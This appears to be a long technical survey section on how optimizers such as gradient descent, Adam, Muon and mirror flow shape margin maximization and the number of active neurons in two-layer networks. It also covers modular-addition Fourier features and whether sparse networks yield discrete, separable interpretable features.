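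## How the choice of optimizer changes the number of active neurons

Most of the theory concerns gradient descent, but people usually train large models with Adam or newer methods such as Muon, which treats each weight matrix as a whole. These methods lead to margin-maximization problems with different norms of the weights, and the norm alone can determine whether the network with the largest margin has one active neuron or whether all its neurons are active.

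### What a neuron costs under different norms

Gradient descent moves in the direction that reduces the loss fastest per unit of Euclidean length. Steepest descent does the same for other measures of length. If length is the sum of the absolute changes to the weights (the ℓ1 norm), the best step changes only the weight with the largest gradient, which gives coordinate descent. If length is the largest absolute change (the ℓ∞ norm), the best step changes every weight by the same amount, which gives sign descent.

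*Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) extends Lyu and Li's theorem to every method in this family, for homogeneous networks (including ReLU networks) trained with infinitely small steps. Once the loss is low enough, the smoothed margin for the method's norm never decreases, and every limiting direction of the weights is a KKT point of the margin problem with that norm. Unlike Ji and Telgarsky's result for gradient flow, the theorem does not show that the direction converges.

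Let ‖w‖_p be the p-th root of the sum of |w_k|^p, and call a = |v|·‖w‖_p the size of a neuron. Among the rescalings of a ReLU neuron that leave its output unchanged, the one with the smallest ℓp norm has |v| = ‖w‖_p, as with the Euclidean norm. The neuron then adds 2a^(p/2) to the p-th power of the norm, so minimizing the ℓp norm of all the weights means minimizing the sum of a^(p/2) over the neurons. For p = 2, this is the sum of |v|·‖w‖. For p = ∞, minimizing the norm means minimizing the size of the largest neuron.

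Splitting a neuron of size 1 into 100 equal copies of size 0.01 raises the sum from 1 to 10 for p = 1, leaves it at 1 for p = 2 and lowers it to 0.1 for p = 3. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of the largest neuron falls to 0.01.

The best network can also change its directions. Take the inputs (1, 0.3) and (−1, 0.3), both labelled +1, and a network of 100 neurons. The global optima are:

| Norm | Quantity minimized | Input-weight directions | Active neurons |
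|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | sum of √a | (0, 1) | 1 |
| ℓ2 | sum of a | (±1, 0.3) | 2 to 100 |
| ℓ3 | sum of a^1.5 | (±1, 0.55) | 100 |
| ℓ∞ | largest a | (±1, 1) | 100 |

Under ℓ1, the single neuron costs 1.83 and one neuron per point costs 2. Under ℓ2 the order reverses, with 3.33 against 1.92.

In the last two rows, every neuron is active but the neurons point in only two directions. The argument for one direction per activation pattern still works for any p strictly between 1 and ∞, if no neuron's kink passes through a training input. The KKT conditions make |w_k|^(p−1) proportional to |c_k|, where c is the weighted sum of the inputs on which the neuron is active, so the pattern fixes the direction. Under ℓ∞, every w_k with a nonzero c_k must have the maximum size, so the pattern again fixes the direction unless some c_k is zero. Under ℓ1 the argument fails, because a neuron may divide its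 weight in any proportion between coordinates whose |c_k| tie for the largest.

A wide network at the global ℓ∞ optimum also comes close to minimizing a variation norm. Let V be the smallest total size, now measured by |v|·‖w‖_∞, with which any network can score at least 1 on every example. The Carathéodory argument doesn't depend on the norm, so some network with K ≤ n directions attains V. Splitting its neurons into m neurons of nearly equal size makes the largest size at most V/(m − K), and no network of m neurons with these scores can have a largest size below V/m. Spreading the total size over every neuron therefore lowers the ℓ∞ norm, but the neurons need no more than n directions.

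The architecture also affects the number of active neurons. A squared ReLU neuron v·σ(w·x)² is homogeneous of order 3 in its parameters, and for a given a = |v|·‖w‖², its smallest squared parameter norm is proportional to a^(2/3). Splitting the neuron into several with the same total a increases the total squared norm, so with this activation the margin problem for ordinary gradient descent already favours fewer active neurons.

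### Mirror flow with three geometries

Jacobs and Montúfar study a different family of methods in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks*. Mirror flow uses the ordinary gradient but makes the speed of each weight depend on its current size. Formally, one picks a convex function R and lets ∇R(θ), instead of θ, move with velocity −∇L(θ). Each weight then moves at its usual speed divided by the second derivative of R. If R = ½‖θ‖², this is gradient flow. The two alternatives, each with a constant λ > 0, are:

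- The hyperbolic entropy multiplies the usual speed by √(θ² + λ). With λ = 0.1, a weight of 10 moves about 32 times as fast as a weight near zero with the same gradient, so large weights pull ahead.
- A smoothed cubic potential divides the usual speed by 2|θ| + λ. With λ = 1, a weight of 10 moves 21 times more slowly than one near zero, so small weights catch up.

Plain gradient flow also produces the hyperbolic version if one writes every weight as a product of two parameters, so changing how the weights are parametrized can have the same effect as changing the optimizer.

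Jacobs and Montúfar prove that the limiting directions are KKT points of the margin problem, where the norm is ℓ1 for the hyperbolic entropy and ℓ3 for the cubic potential. For two-layer networks, the quantity to minimize is the sum of a^(α/2), where α is 1 for the hyperbolic entropy, 2 for gradient flow and 3 for the cubic potential.

The square-root penalty at α = 1 is not convex and creates local optima of its own. Adding a neuron of size ε adds √ε to the penalty but changes the scores only in proportion to ε, so for small ε the added penalty outweighs any benefit. In the example above, the one-neuron and two-neuron solutions are both local optima. Mirror flow may end at either, so the theorem does not guarantee the fewest neurons possible.

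In their main experiment, Jacobs and Montúfar used a "teacher" network with three neurons to label 200 points on the unit circle, then trained "student" networks of 100 neurons on those labels. To get close to the limit, they raised the learning rate as the loss fell and stopped at a loss of 10⁻⁵⁰. With the hyperbolic entropy, most of the weight was in a few neurons aligned with the teacher's. With the cubic potential, all the neurons stayed active and aligned with the teacher's directions. Gradient descent left many small neurons in more scattered directions.

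| Training method | ℓ1 margin | ℓ2 margin | ℓ3 margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic entropy | 3.31 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.76 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.46 × 10⁻³ |
| Gradient descent | 0.18 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.94 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.34 × 10⁻³ |
| Cubic potential | 0.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.91 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.76 × 10⁻³ |

Each method reached the largest margin of its own kind. The ℓ2 margins were within about 6% of one another, even though one network relied on a few neurons and another used all 100. A nearly maximal ℓ2 margin is therefore weak evidence about the number of active neurons.

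Jacobs and Montúfar also trained the image classifier VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 without momentum, weight decay or batch normalization. For the dense geometry, they used a power of 10 instead of 3. Validation accuracy was 82.0% with the hyperbolic entropy and 81.3% with both gradient descent and the dense geometry. They then pruned the networks by setting the smallest weights in each layer to zero. The hyperbolic network lost less accuracy than the one from gradient descent, and the dense one lost more. This pruning removed individual weights, not neurons, and the weight distribution of the last layer was almost the same under all three methods.

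### Why the predicted network can take exponentially long to appear

The constant λ does not affect the limit, but it has a large effect on the time training takes to get there. When a weight is much smaller than √λ, the hyperbolic speed factor is nearly constant, and the weight moves as it would under gradient descent. The flow increases a margin defined with the sum of √(θ² + λ) over the weights. This sum can exceed the ℓ1 norm by up to √λ per weight, or n√λ for n weights. The two agree closely only once the sum is much larger than n√λ, and it grows only like (log t)^(1/L). The time at which the sum reaches n√λ is therefore of order

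exp((n√λ)^L).

The student network has two inputs and 100 neurons, so n = 300. With L = 2 and λ = 0.1, the formula gives an upper bound of about 10³⁹⁰⁰. This bound is pessimistic, because the student was already sparse at a loss of 10⁻⁵⁰, which corresponds to a time of very roughly 10⁵⁰. With λ = 1/n², the exponent is 1 and the bound is no longer so large.

With a fixed learning rate, the cubic potential and λ = 10, increasing training from 10,000 to 100,000 epochs raised the ℓ3 margin from 1.21 × 10⁻³ to 1.39 × 10⁻³. However, the neurons hardly moved and still looked much like those from gradient descent.

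### Adam and Muon

Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square, plus a small constant ε that prevents division by zero. Without the averaging and ε, Adam divides each weight's gradient by the gradient's absolute value, which is sign descent. This suggests that Adam should maximize the ℓ∞ margin.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* proves this in the KKT sense, with ε = 0. For Muon, the norm is the largest spectral norm (the largest singular value) of any weight matrix. The theorems assume that the network is differentiable, that the direction of its weights converges to one with a positive margin, and that the learning rate falls faster than t^(1/L − 1), which is t^(−1/2) when L = 2. They extend to ReLU networks if every neuron's input on every training example eventually stops changing sign.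 In experiments with two-layer ReLU networks on MNIST, this condition appeared to fail, yet each method still reached the largest margin in its own norm.

Muon's norm is the same for one neuron as for many smaller copies of it, provided the split preserves the ℓ2 norm, because the singular values of the input-weight matrix and the length of the output-weight vector don't change. Extra directions in the first layer also need not increase the spectral norm. For example, ten neurons with orthogonal input weights of length 1 have the same spectral norm as one such neuron. The theorem does not include a neuron count for either method.

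Common learning-rate schedules decay more slowly than these theorems require, and this changes the result. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) shows that a constant learning rate is exactly borderline for a two-layer ReLU network. Adam still leads to a KKT point for the ℓ∞ norm if the gradient's direction converges to a vector with no zero entries. A single dead neuron violates this condition because its gradient is zero. Whether the result holds without this condition is open.

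A proof for deep linear networks shows that when L > 2 and the learning rate is constant, no single norm describes the limits of all Adam runs. Adam's running average of squared gradients decays at a fixed rate, but the loss falls so quickly that new gradients add almost nothing to the average. Gradients from early in training therefore permanently fix the relative step sizes of the weights. From then on, Adam acts like gradient descent with momentum and a separate learning rate for each weight, and it leads to a KKT point for a weighted sum of squares whose coefficients depend on the run's history.

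With Adam, the loss here falls exponentially, at a rate that depends on the memory parameter β₂ and not on the learning rate. At the default β₂ = 0.999, it falls tenfold about every 4,600 steps. With gradient descent, it falls roughly as 1/t.

All this assumes that ε, the small constant in Adam's denominator, is 0. With the usual ε = 10⁻⁸, the gradients eventually become smaller than ε, the denominator becomes nearly constant, and Adam behaves much like gradient descent. Tsilivis and colleagues saw both stages in two-layer networks on MNIST. The ℓ∞ margin rose first. The ℓ2 margin took over only after the loss had fallen below 10⁻⁷, long after accuracy had levelled off, so most real training runs would stop in the first stage.

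In most experiments on simple problems, Adam spreads its weight widely. In *HORST* (2026), a linear classifier had 100 inputs, only two of them informative. Adam gave nearly all 100 inputs weights of the same maximum size, while a multiplicative version of Adam concentrated the weight on the two informative ones. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares Adam with gradient descent on two-layer ReLU networks and clustered data. Gradient descent found a linear boundary with a suboptimal margin, while Adam found a nonlinear one with more diverse features and higher test accuracy.

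*Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025), however, reports a counterexample in which Adam can help recover a sparse target in diagonal networks, where each input has its own weights. The explanation involves gradient noise near a perfect fit and depends on the matrix of second derivatives of the loss being diagonal.

### Large steps

Gradient flow also leaves out the size of the steps. Classical theory asks for a step size below 2 divided by the largest curvature of the loss, and practical training often exceeds that. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, worked out what happens then in a very small network,

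f(x) = σ(wx + b) + σ(−wx + b) + g,

trained on the points −1, 0 and 1 with labels +1, −1 and +1. Every perfect classifier has |w| > |b|. If gradient descent with a constant step size stays in that region, (|w|, b, g) converges in direction to (2, 0, −1), which has the largest margin, even when the steps exceed the classical limit.

Starting from w = 0.2, b = 0.1 and g = −0.1, with a step size of 256, the loss jumps from 1.9 to about 96 after one step and drops to about 10⁻¹⁴ after the second. Some other starting points and step sizes push b below −|w|. Both neurons are then off on all three points, so their gradients are zero and the loss can never fall below 1.91.

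Nguyen and colleagues saw the same two outcomes with 16 neurons on two MNIST digits: 23 of 30 runs fitted the data, and seven ended with every neuron inactive. Large steps can thus kill neurons, reducing the number of active ones for reasons unrelated to the margin. Even late in successful runs, neurons kept switching on and off for some images. In the small network, this happens because both kinks converge to the middle training point. The theorems for Adam and Muon on ReLU networks exclude this kind of switching. The analysis also fixes the output weights and the number of neurons, so the effect of large steps in wide networks remains open.

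### What carries over to everyday training

The limit on the number of directions carries over to other optimizers better than any preference for few active neurons, because it depends on the KKT conditions, which take a similar form for most of these norms. The ℓ∞ norm associated with Adam favors keeping every neuron active. Adding weight decay to Adam does not obviously change this. Gronich and Vardi cite a result by Xie and Li that when smooth networks are trained with AdamW (Adam with weight decay), the limit points of training satisfy the KKT conditions for minimizing the loss under a bound on the ℓ∞ norm.

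The late phase of training may also matter less than these theorems suggest. Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks with gradient descent until they fitted data from a sparse teacher, then switched to coordinate descent. The switch improved test accuracy only slightly, far less than using coordinate descent from the start. Much of the difference between optimizers therefore arises before the networks fit the data, when the margin theorems do not yet apply. The proofs of early alignment cover that phase, but only for gradient descent and gradient flow.

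## Modular addition: a case where the largest margin fixes what each neuron does

Addition modulo a prime p is unusual in that we can list in advance the features that a network ought to find. The inputs are two whole numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1, and the label is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. For p = 71, the inputs 50 and 30 give 9. The network receives each number as a one-hot vector, a list of 71 entries with a single 1, and has one output for each of the 71 possible answers.

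The useful features are waves such as cos(2πζa/p), whose frequency ζ is the number of full periods it completes as a runs through its p values. There are (p − 1)/2 different frequencies, or 35 for p = 71. For each frequency, cos(2πζ(a + b − c)/p) is largest when c is the right answer, so a network that computes this wave for every c can add. Nanda and colleagues analyzed small transformers trained on this task and found such waves in the weights. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) showed that margin maximization alone can explain them in a two-layer network.

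### From the whole network to the best neuron

Their network has squared activations and no biases. Its output for answer c is the sum over neurons of

(u(a) + v(b))²·w(c),

where u, v and w are lists of p weights. This is homogeneous of order 3. With more than two classes, an example's margin is the output for the right answer minus the largest output for a wrong one.

Morwani and colleagues measure the weights by the L2,3 norm, which is the cube root of the sum of the cubed lengths of the neurons' weight vectors (u, v, w). A neuron's output also grows with the cube of its weight vector's length, so splitting the neuron into smaller copies changes neither this norm nor the variation norm. The ordinary sum of squares would favour fewer neurons, as it does with squared ReLUs.

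The theorem assumes that the training data contain all p² pairs and that the loss includes an explicit penalty on this norm. As the penalty's strength goes to zero, the normalized margin of the global minimizers approaches the largest possible value. The theorem does not cover whether gradient descent finds a global minimizer.

Replacing the largest wrong output with the average wrong output, then averaging over all examples, gives an upper bound on the margin. By the earlier dual bound with equal weight on every example, no network of norm 1 can have a larger margin than the score of the best single neuron of length 1.

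Expanding the square gives u(a)², v(b)² and 2u(a)v(b). The first two contribute nothing to the averaged score, since each involves only one of the two numbers. What remains is proportional to

Σ U_ζ V_ζ W_ζ cos(phase mismatch), summed over the frequencies ζ,

where U_ζ, V_ζ and W_ζ are the amplitudes of frequency ζ in the three lists. The neuron's length limits the sum of the squared amplitudes. If frequency ζ gets a share z of that budget, its product of amplitudes is at most (z/3)^(3/2). The power is greater than 1, so one frequency with the whole budget beats any division. Two frequencies with half each give 2·(½)^(3/2), or 71% of the best score.

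The best neurons therefore have one frequency, with equal amplitudes in u, v and w and with phases α, β and α + β. The largest margin is

√(2/27) / (√p·(p − 1)),

or about 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ for p = 71.

The network reaches this bound only if every example has the same margin and all the wrong answers to an example get the same score. The output, as a function of c, is then flat except for a spike at the right answer. A spike contains every frequency in equal amounts, and each neuron can produce only one, so the network needs at least one neuron for every frequency.

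Morwani and colleagues build a network that attains the bound with eight neurons per frequency. The wave in a + b − c expands into four products of three waves, and two squared neurons can compute each product because (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy. The total is 4(p − 1) neurons, or 280 for p = 71, and the theorem holds for any width at or above that. Six neurons per frequency, or 210 in total for p = 71, also attain the bound if neuron k, for k from 0 to 5, has phases of 60k degrees in u and 240k degrees in v, because all the unwanted terms then cancel.

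### Trained networks

Morwani and colleagues trained a network of 500 neurons on all 5,041 pairs for p = 71, using gradient descent with a small L2,3 penalty. The normalized margin approached the predicted maximum. In almost every neuron, nearly all the power of the input weights was at one frequency, and the neurons were spread almost evenly over the 35 frequencies.

They also trained a ReLU network with an ordinary squared penalty, which the theorem does not cover. Together, its neurons again covered all the frequencies, but each neuron's strongest frequency typically accounted for about 90% of its power.

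*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern under more usual conditions, with 512 ReLU neurons, p = 23 and the AdamW optimizer. Each neuron settled on one main frequency, all 11 frequencies appeared, and the phases of neurons sharing a frequency were spread nearly evenly. When the ReLU in the trained network was replaced by x² or |x|, without retraining, the network still had 100% accuracy. With x or x³, accuracy fell to about 4%. The ReLU is the average of x and |x|, and the linear parts cancel when the phases are evenly spread. This makes the squared activation in the theorem look less artificial.

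### Clean neurons and few neurons

Each neuron in the largest-margin network has a single, identifiable frequency. But the network needs all 35 frequencies and, in the known constructions, several neurons for each. Four networks that all add correctly modulo 71 show that having single-frequency neurons has little to do with having few neurons. Their margins are given as a share of the largest margin, at equal L2,3 norm.

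| Network | Neurons | Frequencies per neuron | Frequencies in the network | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All frequencies | 210 | 1 | 35 | 100% |
| Frequencies 1, 5, 14, 17 and 25 | 30 | 1 | 5 | 65% |
| One frequency | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.4% |
| Lookup table | 10,082 | 35 | 35 | 17% |

The lookup table, another construction by Morwani and colleagues, has two neurons for each pair of inputs. Each neuron has equal power at every frequency, which is as far from clean as possible. Its margin is still more than 40 times that of the six-neuron network, whose output for the right answer exceeds the outputs for neighbouring answers by only 1 − cos(2π/71), or about 0.004 of the wave's height. Maximizing the margin on this task means using many more neurons than the task requires.

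The largest margin also does not limit the number of distinct directions. The frequency takes one of 35 values, but α and β can be any angles, and an infinitely wide network could spread its weight over all of these angles and still be optimal. The earlier argument for one direction per activation pattern does not apply here because it relied on ReLU neurons being linear within a pattern, and squared neurons are not.

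"Clean" also has a limited meaning, because squaring the sum of two waves gives waves in a − b, 2a and 2b as well as in a + b. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) measures what share of the neurons' variation depends only on a + b. Even in the largest-margin network this share is only 2/5, and only the neurons' combined output depends on a and b solely through their sum.

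The gap widens with more summands. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the theorem to k summands, with the activation x^k and the L2,k+1 norm. Each neuron still has one frequency and every frequency still appears, but their construction uses 2^(2k−2)·(p − 1) neurons. That is 8 neurons per frequency for two summands, 32 for three and 128 for four, though they note that a smaller width may be possible. They trained a network of the construction's width, 2,944 neurons, for four summands and p = 47. Its neurons had almost all their power at one frequency and covered the frequencies almost evenly.

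### Frequencies that emerge one at a time

The margin theorem describes the endpoint of training. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes how a network with squared activations might reach it from very small initial weights under the squared loss. The paper approximates gradient flow by alternating between two steps. In the first, neurons too small to affect the output each turn to match the remaining error, as in early alignment. The second begins when one of them grows large enough to affect the output, and the active neurons then together reduce the loss as far as they can. The remaining small neurons then repeat the first step with the error that is left.

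For one-hot inputs, a small neuron first maximizes a quantity with the same form as the single-neuron score in the margin proof, so the same single-frequency neurons maximize it. Kunin and colleagues also allow encodings that represent the numbers as cyclic shifts of a fixed list x. The network then learns the frequencies of x from strongest to weakest. Halving a frequency's strength multiplies the lower bound on its waiting time by eight, other things being equal.

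One experiment used p = 20, 18 neurons and a list x made of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. In theory, the loss should fall in steps from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31 and finally to zero. The trained network learned the three frequencies in order from strongest to weakest. Its neurons ended up in three groups, one for each frequency, with different phases within each group. If training stops between steps, the network has learned only some of the frequencies, but each neuron can already have a single frequency.

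The link between Kunin and colleagues' procedure and gradient flow is not fully proved. They prove that the two match for diagonal linear networks, but for modular addition they assume that a whole group of neurons becomes active at once.

All frequencies are equally strong in a one-hot vector, so the data give none of them an advantage. He et al. show that, with squared activations and small initial weights, the frequencies compete within each neuron, and the one with the largest initial amplitude and the best-aligned phases tends to win. If each of 512 neurons ends up with one of 11 frequencies at random, the chance that any frequency is missing is negligible. With 20 neurons, one or two would typically be missing.

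Early training can produce clean neurons and, in a wide network, all the frequencies before the margin has any effect. This weakens the case that margin maximization explains the experiments. The measured margin did approach the predicted one, which is better evidence, but those runs used the penalty for which the theorem holds.

### Networks that use only some frequencies

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report networks that rely on a few frequencies. Each changes at least one condition of the margin theorem, so their results don't contradict it.

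*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares how many frequencies different architectures learn. Networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learned a number of frequencies equal to about half the modulus, in agreement with the theorem. Adding a second hidden layer, or a trainable embedding that turns each number into a learned vector, reduced the count to roughly the logarithm of the modulus.

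A few frequencies are enough for a useful margin. If each frequency contributes a wave of height 1, a bound proved by McCracken and colleagues gives five random frequencies for modulus 71 at least a 90% chance of putting the right answer ahead of every wrong one by 0.5. For a modulus of a million, 13 random frequencies have at least the same chance of a lead of 1.3. A good choice of frequencies does much better than the bound. The five in the table give a lead of 3.3.

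The choice of norm can also reverse the ranking. Under the ordinary sum of squares, the 30-neuron network in the table has a normalized margin about 1.7 times that of the 210-neuron network. A trainable embedding raises the order of a ReLU network from 2 to 3, so ordinary weight decay may favour fewer frequencies in such a network for a similar reason. This is a guess, and McCracken and colleagues write that they do not know why the switch happens.

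Regularization and the training rule also affect how networks use frequencies. *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization* (2026) reports that, in experiments with 512 hidden neurons and 48 frequencies, strong weight decay concentrated the neurons on a few low frequencies, while a different penalty on the norm gave clusters of about ten neurons for each frequency. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tested networks for p = 31 by removing frequencies from their inputs. All the networks relied on a small set of frequencies, but those trained with a rule called credit equalization spread their dependence over more frequencies than those trained with the reference rule.

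Morwani and colleagues extend their result to other finite groups, where irreducible representations take the place of frequencies. Each neuron in a largest-margin network still uses only one representation, but for some groups the network as a whole uses only a subset of them.

Very narrow networks can lack clean neurons. Memana (2026) proved in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* that a single ReLU neuron can switch off during training with its power spread over all the frequencies. This happens with positive probability under Gaussian initial weights. An appendix drafted by GPT-5.6 Sol adds a case in which the neuron stays active but memorizes one entry of the addition table. A single neuron cannot solve the task, so its loss never approaches zero and the margin theorems do not apply.

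Training length matters most when the network sees only part of the addition table. In experiments by He and colleagues, the network trained on 75% of the pairs with strong weight decay. It first memorized them with neurons that mixed several frequencies, and weight decay removed the weaker frequencies later, as accuracy on the held-out pairs rose. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan found that held-out accuracy can become high well before the neurons depend mainly on the sum. In 20 runs with 512 ReLU neurons and p = 31, held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90%, while the share of the neurons' variation that depended only on the sum rose from about 0.02 to just 0.12.

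## From few neurons to discrete and separable features

In modular addition, whether the neurons were clean had little to do with how few there were. In general, the step from few neurons to tidy features depends on two properties.

Features are *discrete* if the neurons point in finitely many isolated directions. Every network of finite width has finitely many directions, so their number must also stop growing as the network gets wider. In practice, the gaps between clusters of neurons should also be much larger than the clusters, as they are for the clusters Liang and colleagues found, which are at most about 0.045 degrees across. A thousand neurons spread evenly around a circle are not discrete, because doubling the width doubles the number of directions and halves the gaps.

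Features are *separable* if their contributions add up, so that we can remove any one feature and change the output by exactly its contribution, whichever others remain.

### What few neurons and a small norm provide

A network with few distinct directions,

f(x) = c₁σ(u₁·x) + … + c_kσ(u_k·x),

already has both properties. Deleting neuron j changes the output by −c_jσ(u_j·x), and deleting two neurons changes it by the sum of the two changes. In the XOR example each neuron is active on one training input, so deleting it sets that input's score to zero and leaves the other three scores alone. If the penalty includes the biases, de Dios and Bruna's theorem adds that all minimal-norm networks for the same data take their directions from one finite list.

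However, the neurons' contributions add up in every two-layer network, including one with a million random neurons. Having few neurons only makes the list of contributions short enough to read.

A small norm does help with separability, because it limits how much the neurons can cancel. Take the points (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). Two networks with two neurons each fit them exactly:

- σ(x) − σ(x − 1)
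- 100σ(x) − 100σ(x − 0.01)

At x = 2, both networks output 1, the first as 2 − 1 and the second as 200 − 199. Deleting the second neuron raises the output to 2 in the first network and to 200 in the second. With free biases, their norms are 2 and 200, and the first network computes the unique minimal-norm fit. Both networks have the same number of neurons, but minimizing the norm selects the first, whose neurons make contributions about as large as the network's output.

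A two-layer network with one output computes a sum with one term per neuron, so if few neurons are active, the output splits almost by definition into a few discrete and separable terms. It is harder to say whether these terms should be called "features", and whether the theorems limit their number in a large model.

### More training examples than neurons

The representer theorem gives a bound of n neurons for n training examples. A language model trains on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicting each one is a training example. One layer of such a model has perhaps tens of thousands of neurons, so a bound in the trillions would hold even if every neuron were active.

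With several outputs the bound is even larger. In *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023), Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues prove that n² neurons are enough, whatever the numbers of inputs and outputs. For a trillion examples, that is 10²⁴ neurons. The same counting as for deep networks shows that n examples and D outputs need at most n·D neurons. If D is larger than n, the n lists of outputs span at most n dimensions, and any part of a neuron's output weights outside that span adds to the norm without helping the fit. That leaves n·n numbers to match, so n² neurons are enough.

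Shenouda and colleagues also prove bounds that depend on the dimension of a layer's representations instead of the number of examples. By the same counting argument, if the neurons' activations over the training data span r dimensions and the layer's outputs span s, then r·s of the existing neurons can produce the same outputs without a larger norm. With r = 100 and s = 50, 5,000 neurons are enough, regardless of the amount of data. But if a layer has 20,000 neurons with linearly independent activations, r is 20,000 and the bound is again no smaller than the number of neurons in the layer.

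Minimizing the norm does give the fewest neurons in some cases with many input dimensions. Nakhleh and Nowak cite such a result by Ergen and Pilanci, which requires special conditions on the data and more input dimensions than training examples. Language models, by contrast, have far more training examples than input dimensions.

### What an optimal neuron responds to

At a KKT point, a neuron's input weights are a weighted sum of the training examples on which it is active, provided no example lies exactly on its kink. Concepts therefore affect the weights only through the examples. The sum may align with a property we can name, but minimizing the norm can also favour a mixture of unrelated properties.

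Suppose one input coordinate records whether a picture contains a cat, another records whether it contains a car, and the label is +1 for either. The training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A network with one neuron for cats and one for cars needs a total weight of 2 to score 1 on both inputs, while a single neuron pointing along (1, 1) needs only √2. As with the 100 orthogonal inputs earlier, sharing is the only optimum, so the largest-margin network has a single cat-or-car direction at every width. With k such properties, the total weight is √k for one shared neuron and k for separate ones.

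One could say this neuron represents the property "cat or car", which is all the label depends on. But deleting a neuron to remove the network's response to cats also removes its response to cars.

Properties that always occur together also merge into one neuron. If the only training input is (1, 1), a diagonal neuron fits it with a weight of 0.71, while using one neuron per property needs a total weight of 1. The neurons in modular addition do match features we can name, because the symmetry of the task makes single waves the best neurons.

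### One function, several lists of neurons

If the biases are not penalized, several networks can fit the data with the same minimal norm but different features. In the earlier example with the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3), one such network has a single kink at 1.5 and another has kinks at 1 and 2, so the data and the norm do not determine whether there is one feature or two.

Sometimes even the whole function fails to determine the neurons. In an earlier example, three unit vectors u₁, u₂ and u₃ in the plane, 120 degrees apart, gave six neurons that cancel exactly. Moving three of those neurons to the other side of the equation gives

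σ(u₁·x) + σ(u₂·x) + σ(u₃·x) = σ(−u₁·x) + σ(−u₂·x) + σ(−u₃·x)

for every input x. Both sides have a total weight of 3, which is the function's variation norm, yet they have no direction in common. Whenever a neuron on the left is active, its counterpart on the right is off. Averaging the two networks gives a third with six directions and the same norm. All of these networks are discrete and separable, but someone who read features off the neurons would come up with three different lists for one function.

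The theorem of de Dios and Bruna limits this ambiguity but doesn't remove it, because the finite list can contain all six directions and different solutions can put weight on different ones.

### Several outputs reward sharing

A layer inside a deep network has many outputs, so each neuron has a vector of output weights v_j instead of a single number. Shenouda and colleagues show that weight decay is then equivalent to the penalty

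‖v₁‖·‖w₁‖ + … + ‖v_m‖·‖w_m‖,

which statisticians know as the multi-task lasso. Suppose two outputs both need the same neuron, with input weights of length 1 and an output weight of 1. One neuron serving both costs √2, the length of the vector (1, 1). Two neurons serving one output each cost 2. For 100 outputs the costs are 10 and 100.

Sharing a neuron between outputs can lower the variation norm even when the outputs have different constraints. Let a and b be two inputs of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees. Output A must be at least 1 on a, and output B must be at least 1 on b, with no other constraints. Separate neurons pointing at a and b give a variation norm of 2. A single neuron halfway between them has an activation of 0.87 on each input, so its output weights must be 1.15, which gives a norm of 1.63. The shared neuron gives a lower norm than separate neurons at any angle below 90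 degrees, although it points at neither input.

Shenouda and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the penalty encourages features that are useful for several tasks. But sharing neurons makes it harder to remove one task's features, since deleting a shared neuron changes every output that uses it. One has to edit individual output weights instead.

Sharing also does not guarantee the fewest neurons. According to Nakhleh and Nowak, earlier work on networks with one input and several outputs found that a variant of this penalty always has a solution with at most n neurons, but that this solution is rarely the sparsest.

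### When neurons are scarce

All these optimal networks can have as many neurons as they need. But many researchers think that large models have too few neurons and therefore use superposition, representing more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons.

For example, suppose a layer has only two numbers to represent three features. It can give the features directions in the plane 120 degrees apart, and a later neuron can detect a feature by taking the dot product with its direction and applying the ReLU. If only one feature is present, its detector outputs 1, while the other two get −½, which the ReLU turns into 0. If two features are present, their detectors output only ½ each. Features that occur together therefore interfere, so the scheme works well when this is rare.

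These three features are still discrete, and separable as long as they occur one at a time. But there are only two coordinates, so each feature cannot have its own. Superposition therefore challenges the assumption that features are neurons more than the idea that features are discrete.

How much this matters for large models depends on whether they are short of neurons. They are by the standard of the representer theorem, since training on a trillion tokens with 1.3 million neurons means about 770,000 examples per neuron. On this view, theorems that allow unlimited width describe a different situation. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) also start from the premise that neurons are scarce in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They hold that models use superposition to fit in more circuits, and that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context.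 They trained a one-layer transformer to study one expected side effect, which is that some connections between interpretable components are useless or harmful to the model's behaviour.

Others think superposition in neurons is rare. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, points out that a big enough network does not need it. Even in a network close to its full capacity, Linsefors expects superposition only in the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer, with each layer adding its results. The neurons are in the MLP layers, which are two-layer networks inside the transformer. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. One method for breaking MLP layers into components also yielded fewer active components than there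 are neurons.

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes that a shortage of neurons leads to arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata trained improved versions of the image classifier InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly understandable at every size. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one might have several for particular kinds of car. If this holds generally, having fewer neurons makes features coarser but does not mix unrelated ones.

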